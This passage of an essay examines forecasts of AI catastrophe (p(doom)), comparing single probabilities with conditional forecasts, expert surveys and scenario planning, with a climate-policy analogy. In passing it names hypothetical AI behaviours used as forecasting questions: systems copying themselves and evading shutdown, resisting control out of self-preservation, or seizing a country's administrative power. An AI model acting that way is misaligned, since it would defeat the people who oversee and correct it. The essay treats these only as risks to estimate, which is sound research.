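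The researchers said both sides could summarise each other's arguments well. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's position left out the claim that opened the group's own summary: "non-extinction requires many things to go right, some of which seem unlikely".

Two people can agree about every step in the development of AI and still give very different probabilities of catastrophe. Suppose both think that each of five independent steps has an 80% chance of going well. One believes that humanity survives only if all five go well. That has a probability of 0.8⁵, or 33%, so this person puts the chance of catastrophe at 67%. The other believes that catastrophe happens only if all five go badly, which has a probability of 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. Their final figures differ by a factor of about 2,000. They would do better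 to discuss whether one failure is enough to cause catastrophe than whether a particular step should be 80% or 70%.

Another reader suggested that the concerned group might prefer theory because of the position it was defending. Sceptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while anyone who predicts a break with history has to argue why the future will be different. A third replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever makes them.

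### What AI experts know about the arguments

Samin (*In partial defence of p(doom)*) also uses the number to decide how to talk to people who build AI. If an employee of a leading company gives a figure below 1%, he thinks they probably haven't heard the arguments or are "maybe dumb in some ways". If they say 80%, he skips the arguments and talks about what someone in their position should do.

His guess about ignorance has some support in Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and got 111 replies. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Field asked how well they knew certain ideas and how strongly they agreed with nine statements about AI. Despite the paper's title, he did not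 ask for probabilities.

The answers fell into two clusters. Respondents in the first thought of AI as a tool that people can control. They tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a misbehaving system, and that others exaggerated the risk of catastrophe. Respondents in the second thought of advanced AI as an agent that might resist control, and tended to expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

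Only 21% said they knew the idea of *instrumental convergence* well or fairly well. This is the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will seek some of the same things along the way, such as resources and their own survival. Field also asked about *scalable oversight*, the search for ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew that idea well, 15% thought people could always switch off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

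Field's data give only modest support to his suggestion that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people exaggerate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. People may also read about AI safety because they are already worried. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship programme in which Field did the study, and nine in ten of the people he emailed never replied.

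He also tested whether reading changed people's minds. Each respondent read one of four short texts (three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article about AI) and then rated the statements again. Their opinions hardly moved. This result and the sceptics who put in 80 hours in 2023 and finished at 0.12% make Samin's rule look unreliable. Someone with a figure below 1% may never have heard the arguments, or may have studied them for weeks and rejected them.

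Verbal answers can hide disagreement too. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. Since those figures add up to 120%, at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both. Those people may think the risk is 2% when others say 20%, or 0.01% when others say 1%, and we can't tell which without asking for a number.

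### Equal numbers, different beliefs

Two people can also give the same number while disagreeing about how likely superintelligence is and how dangerous it would be. Suppose Carla thinks there is an 80% chance that someone builds a superintelligence by 2050, and a 12.5% chance that it causes a catastrophe if they do. Dev thinks the chance of someone building one by then is only 12.5%, but the chance of catastrophe if they do is 80%. Assuming that nothing else could cause a catastrophe, both put its probability at 10%, and they would count as agreeing on Shapira's show. Yet Carla might support building superintelligence with better safeguards, while Dev would want to forbid it and might feel less urgency. If someone announced a superintelligence tomorrow, her estimate would rise to 12.5% and his to 80%.

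Two people with the same knowledge can also give different numbers. CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with a star on one side that you can see and possible stars on three other sides. If asked how confident you are that a star will come up, you might answer one in six, because you know of only one star. If asked whether a star could come up, you might answer four in six. Someone who had to name a single probability, and thought each unknown side equally likely to have a star or not, would say 2.5 in six, or about 42%. CSET argues that AI risk mostly involves this kind of ignorance. If so, people's figures may differ partly because of how they treat what nobody knows.

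### Badges and herding

Samin's rule shows how giving a number can end a conversation. Someone who says 0.1% and hears that only an uninformed person would say so has little reason to go on, and someone who says 90% will get the same response from people on the other side. In both cases the listener has judged the person by their conclusion without hearing how they reached it. Anyone who knows which figure their colleagues respect also has a reason to give that figure.

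Samin recognizes this problem and complains of "keynesian beauty contests". The economist John Maynard Keynes compared investors to people who win a prize by guessing which faces other contestants will find prettiest. Similarly, people may answer a question about AI by estimating what well-informed people are supposed to say. Samin thinks this would happen even if nobody stated probabilities. But he also recommends telling newcomers that Geoffrey Hinton puts the risk above 50%, as a reason to take the arguments seriously. That is a fair introduction, since founders of a field rarely regret their life's work, but a listener may adopt Hinton's figure without ever considering the arguments.

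The 2023 collaboration offers some evidence that people follow their own side. One of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is sensible, since people whose judgement you trust have probably learned something if they change their minds. But if every member of a group waits for the others to lower their estimates first, the published figures will stay the same even after the evidence has changed.

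### Who answered the question

A median also depends on who answers. At the Harvard book talk, the average estimate was 50.5% before the talk and rose only to 56.9% after it, so most of the final figure reflects what the audience already believed.

Kestin and Soares also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Other pollsters had used exactly the same words, which makes the comparison cleaner. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey and 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Two years of AI progress may explain some of the difference, but people who attend a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are unlikely to be typical even of Harvard. Their estimates before the talk were also similar whether or not they knew much about the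 subject, whereas among Field's respondents the less informed were less worried. The title had probably attracted worried newcomers and put off unworried ones.

The same caution applies to the tournament. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and a reader of the full results noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The 3% median is the view of specialists who were willing to spend months debating existential risk. Rosenberg and colleagues chose their 22 participants because they disagreed, so the gap between 0.12% and 20% doesn't show how common either view is.

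Asking two people for their probabilities takes a minute, and may reveal a disagreement that would have gone unnoticed if both had just called the risk "serious". Finding out why they disagree takes far longer. The 2023 participants spent about a thousand hours between them to learn that they disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. All four disagreements were reflected in the 25% and the 0.1% they gave at the start, but nobody could have identified them from those two figures.

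## Do conditional probabilities do the same work?

The 2023 participants found out why they disagreed by asking one another what they would think if an AI could copy itself and evade shutdown, if alignment research succeeded, or if two major powers went to war. Many critics of the single number want forecasters to publish answers like these instead. Yudkowsky, for example, asks for probabilities conditional on particular actions.

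### What a condition adds

People choosing between options need to know what is likely to follow from each one. METR (2025) tried to supply this in a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters about several hypothetical test results. One question asked how likely AI progress would be to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. A company that got such a test result could look up what the forecasters expected and prepare for it. A plain probability of a threefold acceleration would help much less, because it also covers the cases in which AI fails the test.

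Conditional probabilities also separate two questions that a single number combines. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* distinguishes how hard it is to handle superintelligence from how competently people will handle it. Evan Hubinger has spent years on the first question, but his figure of more than 10% also depends on what Congress and the Chinese government will do, and his job gives him no special knowledge of that. If he gave a separate probability of catastrophe for each course governments might take, readers could combine his views on alignment with someone else's views on politics.

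There is some evidence that the separation is informative. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030, and to forecast the American economy both overall and for particular speeds of progress. Experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive, which their overall forecasts alone could not have shown.

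Conditional figures are also less likely to encourage fatalism, because they show readers that the outcome depends on what people do.

### Slow and rapid progress

The fullest set of conditional forecasts of AI catastrophe comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs and surveys about once a month. Its members are computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from the AI industry, and the institute puts the same questions to superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

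The institute described two versions of the world in 2030. In the slow-progress version, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress version, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. For each version, panel members estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe, in the usual sense of killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The table shows the median expert's answers.

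| | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk | about 30% | 67% |

Assuming rapid progress raises the estimate for 2030 about twelvefold and the estimates for 2050 and 2100 fivefold. In their written comments, optimists and pessimists agreed that this is because faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity.

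For rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, which leaves about five percentage points for causes other than AI. If the 2% chance of an AI catastrophe under slow progress is about 30% of the total, that total is about 7%, which also leaves about five points. So the experts seem to expect rapid progress to raise the danger from AI while other dangers stay about the same. These figures are approximate because the medians may come from different people.

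The panel's next survey used the same approach for benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The median expert also expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 years if progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid.

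Conditional probabilities let a reader weigh these gains against the danger, which is impossible with a single probability of catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe by 2100 is eight percentage points higher if progress is rapid, and a catastrophe today would kill at least 820 million people, so the extra danger amounts to at least 66 million expected deaths. To offset that, rapid progress would have to prevent 1.15 million deaths a year from the three diseases for 57 years. This comparison leaves out most of the benefits, including the longer lives, and counts only the smallest possible catastrophe.

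### Putting the single number back together

The two figures for 2100 do not say how worried the median expert is. That depends on how likely rapid progress is. If q is the probability of rapid progress, and slow progress is the only alternative, the law of total probability gives

P(catastrophe by 2100) = 10% × q + 2% × (1 − q) = 2% + 8q percentage points

Someone who gives rapid progress a 25% chance should therefore put the chance of catastrophe at 4%, and someone who gives it 75% should put it at 8%. An expert who publishes the 2% and 10% estimates but not q has left out part of the forecast. A journalist could report either figure as the expert's view, and the expert could later point to whichever one looked better.

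This formula leaves out moderate progress, which the panel thinks is most likely. In February 2026 the median expert on the panel put the chance of slow progress by 2030 at about 24%, moderate progress at 50% and rapid progress at 20%. Scaled to add up to 100%, these are about 25%, 54% and 21%. The institute's summary of the May survey gives no figure for catastrophe if progress is moderate. The overall chance of catastrophe by 2100 is about 3.7% if moderate progress is as safe as slow progress, and about 8% if it is as dangerous as rapid progress.

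Medians also do not combine exactly. Suppose three forecasters all think that AI is dangerous only if progress is rapid:

- one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and catastrophe a 40% chance if it happens, which makes 4% overall;
- another gives 50% and 10%, which makes 5%;
- the last gives 20% and 1%, which makes 0.2%.

Multiplying the median weight (20%) by the median conditional probability (10%) gives 2%, but the median of the three overall figures is 4%.

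The error can be small. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the survey by Karger and colleagues, gives economists' average weights as 47% for moderate progress and 14% for rapid progress, which leaves 39% for slow progress. The median economist expected yearly growth in 2050 of 2.0% with slow progress, 2.8% with moderate progress and 3.5% with rapid progress. The weighted average is about 2.6%, close to the median economist's direct forecast of 2.5%. The method may do worse for catastrophe, because estimates of growth differ by a few points while estimates of the probability of catastrophe can differ by a factor of thousands.

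Forecasters' values for q vary a lot. The median expert in the survey by Karger and colleagues gave rapid progress a 10% chance, half the LEAP figure, even though the two surveys overlapped. The superforecaster who writes Bayesian Investor (2026) gave it 49%. In the simple two-case formula, with the same pair of conditional figures, weights of 10%, 20% and 49% give overall estimates of 2.8%, 3.6% and 5.9%. The choice of q therefore changes the estimate by about a factor of two here, much less than the gap between worried experts and sceptics. It matters much more when the conditional figures are further apart. Someone who says "80% if anyone builds superintelligence, and almost nothing otherwise" could have an overall estimate anywhere between zero and 80%.

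Whether a decision-maker needs q depends on what they can influence. The American and Chinese governments can affect how fast AI develops, so the difference between the two cases matters most to them. The government of New Zealand has little influence over AI progress but still has to decide how much food and medicine to stockpile. If a larger stockpile is worth its cost only when the chance of catastrophe is above 5%, New Zealand should buy it only if q is above 37.5%. Insurers, hospitals and most families are in the same position.

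### Business as usual

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri et al., 2026) reports a study that used conditions of a different kind. MIT and the University of Queensland ran it in late 2025 as a three-round Delphi study, in which participants answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The 272 experts estimated how much harm each of 24 risks from AI would do between 2025 and 2030, first under "business as usual" and then with "pragmatic mitigations".

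The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives the chance of a catastrophic outcome from each of 24 AI risks under two scenarios. Under business as usual, where companies and governments keep up their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance. With pragmatic mitigations, which are cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, five were still above 10%, including dangerous capabilities, the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks, and the concentration of power. All 24 stayed above 5%.

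The comparison helps policymakers because it suggests that sensible, affordable measures would reduce the danger without removing it. But the study's figures cannot be compared with LEAP's. The study counted an event as catastrophic if it caused a million deaths, $100 billion in damage, or a harm such as the collapse of democratic norms, whereas LEAP's definition requires more than 800 million deaths.

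To get one overall figure, a reader also has to combine the 18 risks, as well as choose a weight for each condition. The highest estimate under business as usual was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities, so the chance of at least one catastrophe must be at least that high. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. But they are not independent, and a single large cyberattack could count under several headings, so the overall figure implied by the experts' answers could be almost anywhere above 21.5%.

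Many readers never learned about the condition. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opened with a "one-in-five chance" that within five years AI will either acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm on a scale that could kill millions. The condition, that companies "stay on the current course", came several paragraphs later. Axios also described the harm in terms of deaths, though an expensive cyberattack that killed no one could meet the definition. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) left the condition out of its headline and opening.

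The University of Queensland's press release, *Preprint warns of catastrophic AI risks if no action is taken*, kept a condition but slightly changed its meaning. "No action" sounds as if companies would take no precautions, whereas business as usual includes the precautions they already take.

Even the institute that designed LEAP has dropped the condition from a forecast in a heading. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a two-part question. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and a middle estimate of 2050 for the date *if* that happens. The heading says experts expect it before 2100, with a "median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which suggests an even chance by then. The two answers imply a 40% chance by 2050 (80% × 50%).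 The overall chance reaches 50% only in about 2057, if the probability rises steadily between 2050 and the experts' next stated date, 2065.

Journalists can misreport single numbers too, as they did with Hubinger's "more than 10%". But leaving out the condition of a conditional probability is a worse error than rounding, because readers then take the figure for the probability of something else.

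### Forecasts that nobody can grade

Forecasters can normally grade a conditional forecast only if its condition happens. If progress is rapid, they can't use the outcome to judge whether 2% was a good estimate for slow progress. If progress is moderate, which the panel thinks is about as likely as not, they can't grade either figure.

Cancelling a question when its condition fails gives forecasters no reason to be dishonest, because a cancelled question doesn't affect their score. But forecasters take longer to build a track record this way. If one condition in five is met, they have to answer five times as many questions to get the same number graded. A track record on AI catastrophe would take especially long to build, since catastrophes are rare and many of the proposed conditions, such as a worldwide treaty, are unlikely.

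Forecasters can avoid much of this problem by giving the probability of the condition as well. Under the logarithmic score, the grade for a complete forecast is the sum of two grades:

ln[P(condition) × P(outcome, given the condition)] = ln P(condition) + ln P(outcome, given the condition)

In the first example, Ana and Ben agreed about the risk with and without a treaty, but Ana thought a treaty was 80% likely and Ben thought it was 20% likely. Suppose the powers sign and no catastrophe follows. Both gave catastrophe a 5% chance in that case, so both score ln 0.95, or −0.05. Adding the score for predicting the treaty gives Ana about −0.27 and Ben about −1.66. If they had published only their conditional probabilities, nobody could tell that Ana had understood the politics much better. Their single probabilities of catastrophe, 10% and 25%, would give slightly different scores, −0.11 and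 −0.29.

It can also be hard to decide whether a condition has been met. The MIT study appeared on 4 June 2026, and on 12 June the US government ordered a halt to foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. If that order counts as a new measure against AI risks, business as usual ended within days and nobody can ever grade the 21.5% estimate. Otherwise, someone has to specify which measures would count.

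LEAP's designers saw a similar problem with their own scenarios. The descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress take up several pages, and people in 2030 may disagree about which one fits. In the panel's first survey, in summer 2025, the institute therefore asked members what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. It then reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as though it were the probability of rapid progress.

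The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed why it is not. Imagine a member who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if that is what happens, and 20% to choose it mistakenly if it isn't. The average share she expects is

23% × 90% + 77% × 20% ≈ 36%

If the organisers grade her by the square of her error, she should answer 36%. If they grade her by its absolute size, she should answer 20%, the more likely result. Neither answer is her actual belief, 23%. Some members probably misread the question and gave their own probability, as at least one superforecaster admitted doing. The institute corrected its wording but argued that it needed a question it could grade. titotal suggested asking for both the member's own probability and a forecast of the panel's vote. The first would give readers q, and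 the second would let researchers grade the panel.

### The treaty and the kind of world that signs it

Ana and Ben's conditional figures differ by 25 percentage points. We can conclude that a treaty would reduce the risk by that much only if the treaty is the sole relevant difference between a world that signs one and a world that does not.

Suppose Eva also gives catastrophe a 5% chance with a treaty and a 30% chance without one. She thinks that relations between the major powers are equally likely to turn out friendly or hostile. They will sign a treaty in nine out of ten friendly worlds and in one out of ten hostile ones. Her estimates of the risk in each case are:

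| Relations between the powers | With a treaty | Without a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| Hostile | 27.5% | 32.5% |

Nine-tenths of the worlds with a treaty are friendly, so the chance of catastrophe in a world with a treaty is 0.9 × 2.5% + 0.1 × 27.5% = 5%. Nine-tenths of the worlds without one are hostile, so the chance there is 0.1 × 7.5% + 0.9 × 32.5% = 30%. The treaty itself accounts for only five points of that 25-point gap, because it lowers the risk by five points in friendly and hostile worlds alike. The other 20 points come from friendly relations, which also make a treaty more likely. A government that spent heavily on a treaty, expecting it to remove 25 points of risk, would have overestimated the benefit by a factor of five.

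The error can go the other way. If governments sign a treaty only after AI has caused a frightening accident, worlds with a treaty may be more dangerous than worlds without one, even though the treaty reduces the danger wherever it is signed.

Statisticians write P(A|B) for the chance of A when one *observes* B, and P(A|do(B)) for the chance of A if someone *brings about* B. People with high levels of vitamin D are about 44% less likely to die in a given year than people with low levels, but they are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D lowers the risk of death only a little, if at all.

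The distinction has caused a long argument about *futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal that governments choose policies using conditional prediction markets. Traders would bet on an outcome such as national welfare, both with and without a policy, and the organisers would cancel the bets on whichever option the government didn't choose. The government would adopt the policy if the price was higher with it than without it. A 2015 post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, objected that such markets estimate non-causal probabilities. The blogger Dynomight (2025) took up the objection in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*.

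One of Dynomight's examples resembles the case of an AI treaty. Traders estimate the risk of nuclear war if President Trump imposes a no-fly zone over Ukraine. They would consider the danger of American and Russian forces fighting each other, but also that a president who had done this was in a combative mood and might do other dangerous things. The market price would include both effects.

Letting the market make the decision doesn't solve the problem. Suppose coin A comes up heads 60% of the time, while coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organisers will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 for heads, and refund everyone who bet on the other one. If traders may find out the truth about coin B before the market closes, they should pay more for it than for coin A. They will win if it always lands heads,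 and if it always lands tails, its price will fall, the organisers will flip coin A, and they will get their money back. Another blogger ran a version of this experiment, and traders bid coin B well above coin A. Dynomight also proves that no payout rule can always make traders bid what they believe about the effect of a choice.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that prices can mislead in this way but thinks people can prevent it. The bias arises when a decision depends on something that someone learned after traders set the price. Hanson would let people with inside information trade, announce the time of the decision just beforehand, and perhaps make some decisions at random. When nobody knows when the decision will come, he would open a new market just before each possible moment, with waiting as one of the options. In the two-coin market, the closing prices did match the coins'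 real chances, because the truth about coin B had been revealed by then.

These remedies suit a company deciding whether to replace its chief executive, but they would be hard to apply to an AI treaty. Heads of government are unlikely to trade on their own negotiations, and no government would sign or reject a treaty at random. Dynomight still sees some value in conditional markets, and recommends reading them as one would read a correlation in medical data.

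Survey respondents can avoid the problem more easily than traders because they can be asked about the effect directly. The MIT study came close to this by asking experts to compare two ways companies and governments might behave. Its participants probably imagined the same world with and without extra precautions, although nobody can check their answers about the scenario that doesn't happen.

LEAP's question is more ambiguous. A member who imagines slow progress might think of a world where AI is technically harder to build, where a war has cut off the supply of chips, or where governments have deliberately slowed development. These worlds carry different dangers, and only the last shows what would happen if a government acted. The institute says only that its scenarios "partially identify" the extra risk from rapid progress. Since the experts' main reason was that speed leaves less time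 to adapt, much of the eight-point gap is probably a real effect of speed. But the earlier comparison between 66 million expected deaths and the lives that faster medical progress would save treated the whole gap as an effect of speed, so it may overstate those deaths.

### Conditions that may never hold

The post that reproduces Yudkowsky's thread recommends giving at least two probabilities of doom, one with everything considered and one that assumes people build superintelligence soon "under present conditions using present techniques". A commenter replied that developers will instead use whatever techniques exist at the time, which may be safer, so the conditional figure could drastically overestimate the real risk. The commenter also expected endless confusion, because some people would take the conditional figure for a forecast of the current course.

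We can infer little about the overall danger from a conditional probability alone. Suppose someone gives extinction a 95% chance if people build superintelligence with present techniques, and thinks there is a 5% chance that they will build it that way. That case adds 4.75 points to the overall probability of extinction. The rest depends on the other 95% of cases. If the chance of extinction in those cases is 2%, the overall figure is about 7%, and if it is 50%, the overall figure is about 52%. Two people who agree on the 95% could therefore disagree widely about how likely extinction is.

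"Present" also changes its meaning from month to month. A forecaster who said 95% in 2023 was talking about different techniques from one who says it now, so comparing the two figures doesn't show whether the danger has grown. Naming the techniques and the year would make the condition definite, but even less likely to hold.

A conditional warning of this kind still gives anyone considering building superintelligence today a reason not to, and it gives regulators a reason to forbid a method before anyone uses it. A parachute maker can reasonably say that a certain design would fail 95% of the time, even if the company never sells one, but passengers can't use that figure to judge how safe the parachutes on sale are.

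### Questions worth asking first

Forecasters still need to decide which conditions are worth asking about, since anyone can invent thousands. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for choosing them. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee first gave the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which the researchers defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, with AI as a direct cause. They then named events that would change that probability a great deal, and each event needed at least a 10% chance of happening. A tree can have several levels, because the researchers sometimes asked what would matter next if the first event had happened.

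The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions that events could settle. One is whether AI systems will take over administrative power in some country by 2030, for example by freezing assets affecting at least 1% of the population for more than a year or by stopping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event and how their probability of extinction would change if it did or didn't happen.

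To compare the questions, McCaslin and colleagues calculated each one's *value of information*, which depends on how much a forecaster expects the answer to move their probability of extinction. A question scores badly if the event would change a person's mind completely but will almost certainly not happen. In a simplified version of the calculation, if U is extinction and C is the event in question, the expected movement is

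P(C) × |P(U|C) − P(U)| + P(not C) × |P(U|not C) − P(U)|

The 2023 question of whether evaluators would find that an AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down shows how the formula works. The hypothetical concerned person started at 25%, gave the finding a 40% chance, and would move to 31% if it happened and 21% if it didn't. The expected movement is 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8 points. The sceptics started at 0.1%, gave the finding a 1% chance, and would move to 1% if it happened and about 0.09% if it didn't. Their expected movement is about 0.02 points, so the question is far less useful to them.

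Both terms contain P(U), the unconditional probability. A question is informative here only if its answer would change P(U), the single number that conditional forecasts are supposed to replace. P(C), P(U|C) and P(U|not C) together determine P(U), so a forecaster who has answered a conditional tree completely has given an unconditional probability, whether or not they state it.

The interview method seems to find better questions than choosing by popularity does. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions that will resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Among questions that will resolve between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically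 significant.

The most informative question for the superforecasters was whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths by 2050 and governments would fail to respond effectively. It achieved 6.3% of the maximum possible value of information, compared with 3.6% for the question about administrative power. The most informative popular question, on whether researchers would succeed in aligning superintelligence, achieved 0.28%. Questions about harm from AI also made up 20% of the interview set, compared with 7% of the questions on the websites.

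These results rest on eight people's quick judgements about very small probabilities, and the method took more than 20 long interviews. Superforecasters valued questions about concrete harm, while experts also wanted to know whether anyone had managed to align advanced AI. The superforecasters were sceptical and most of the experts were very worried, so the study cannot show whether this difference came from their training or their starting opinions.

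McCaslin and colleagues also drew a tree to show how the answers to three of the best questions would change the experts' estimates. The experts had answered different sets of questions, so their conditional probabilities had no common starting point. The researchers therefore started from the experts' average unconditional probability of extinction, 17%, and multiplied it by the average factor by which each answer would change an expert's estimate.

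## Do scenarios without probabilities do the same work?

The experts who helped build the conditional trees first described events, such as AI systems taking over a country's administration, and then gave them probabilities. Some critics of the single figure would stop at the descriptions, because they think a good account of how AI might go wrong is more useful than any percentage.

Harford argues for this with a story from *Scenarios* (1996), a book by Kees van der Heijden, who had led scenario planning at Shell. Van der Heijden met with planners from a large maker of mainframes, the big shared computers that companies used before desktop machines. They had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power in millions of instructions per second, but had not thought seriously about which machines would supply it. Their forecast could have been exactly right even if customers got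 that power from laptops and game consoles. Harford thinks they "should have thrown away their graphs and hired a science-fiction writer."

An AI forecast can fail in the same way. Suppose two ministers hear that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%. One pictures terrorists using a chatbot to design a virus, and funds vaccines and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. The other pictures an AI system copying itself out of a laboratory, and funds data centre security. The 10% figure gives neither minister a reason to change plans.

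However, the planners' mistake was to forecast the wrong quantity. They could have seen the threat by forecasting mainframes' share of computing power, which is also a percentage. But they would have had to imagine a serious rival to the mainframe before thinking to make that forecast. This supports using scenarios to find the right questions and probabilities to weigh the answers, which is close to Hickman's view that numbers supplement scenario planning.

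Harford also suspects that people often make forecasts for small talk, attention or reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, did well by heavily advertising his more successful predictions. Someone who publishes scenarios without probabilities can do this even more easily, because nobody can work out how many of them should have come true.

### Forty futures for the climate

Climate policy is the closest test of what happens when experts publish scenarios without probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate panel, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. *Emissions Scenarios* describes them as "neither predictions nor forecasts". The IPCC grouped them into four families of storylines, treated them all as "equally possible", and declined to say how likely any of them was.

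Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, objected to scenarios without probabilities in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001). He argued that governments need to know how likely severe warming is, and that if experts did not give probabilities, users would make their own estimates with less knowledge. He later added that telling policymakers a meteorite could destroy the Earth is useless unless they also hear how likely that is.

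Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied that future emissions depend on choices people have not yet made, and that scientists cannot repeat history as they can repeat a measurement. They feared that experts' probabilities would hide this uncertainty by giving a false appearance of knowledge. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) added in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* that politicians would find probabilities more credible if they matched the politicians' existing priorities.

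Robinson, an expert reviewer of a US government report on scenarios, gave a different reason for leaving out probabilities. Some scenarios describe a future people want, so that they can plan how to reach it. A city that hopes to stop burning gas by 2040 can use such a scenario even if the plan currently looks unlikely to succeed.

### Readers supplied their own probabilities

Schneider's prediction came true within months. In July 2001 two climate modellers published a probability distribution for future warming, giving 35 of the IPCC's scenarios equal weight. This method is flawed because the answer depends on how many scenarios of each kind people happened to write. If ten out of 40 scenarios involve heavy use of coal, equal weighting gives that future a 25% chance. If the modellers write ten more versions of it, the chance rises to 40%, even though there is no new evidence about coal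 use.

Schenk and Lensink (2007), in *Communicating uncertainty in the IPCC's greenhouse gas emissions scenarios*, found that even the people who wrote the scenarios were inconsistent about whether any of them represented business as usual. The official report said none did, but some of its authors called one family "dynamics-as-usual" in other publications. One popular book treated the scenario with the heaviest fossil fuel use as business as usual. Schenk and Lensink also doubted that the scenarios were equally possible, since several had incomes growing by more than 3% a year for a century, and no country had kept that up for even 50 years. When the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, planned its next environmental report, officials from every member country except the Netherlands asked for a single reference scenario.

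The next generation of scenarios caused a bigger misunderstanding. In the highest, RCP8.5, greenhouse gases trap 8.5 watts more heat per square metre in 2100 than before industrialisation. Its designers chose it to represent the top tenth of the scenarios in the research literature, but many researchers and journalists presented it as what would happen if governments did nothing more. Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, asked them to stop using the worst case as the most likely outcome, and pointed out that it required a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy disagreed. They had argued that RCP8.5 matched the world's total emissions to date better than the lower pathways did, and in *Reply to Hausfather and Peters* (2020) they called it "neither problematic nor misleading".

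Researchers had to estimate the probabilities the scenarios left out to settle part of this dispute. In *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019) asked climate specialists about emissions in 2100, assuming that climate policy stayed "mild, at best". They divided the possible range into six intervals, showed each expert two at a time, and asked how much more likely one was than the other. They then worked out the probability distribution that best fitted each expert's 15 comparisons.

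The typical expert's middle estimate was about 58 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Only three of the 66 experts had a middle estimate in the range of the highest family of scenarios, 104 to 115 billion tonnes, and none had a higher one. Three in 66 is the share of experts who expected emissions around that level, not the probability of reaching that level. Some people declined to take part because they objected to assigning probabilities to scenarios.

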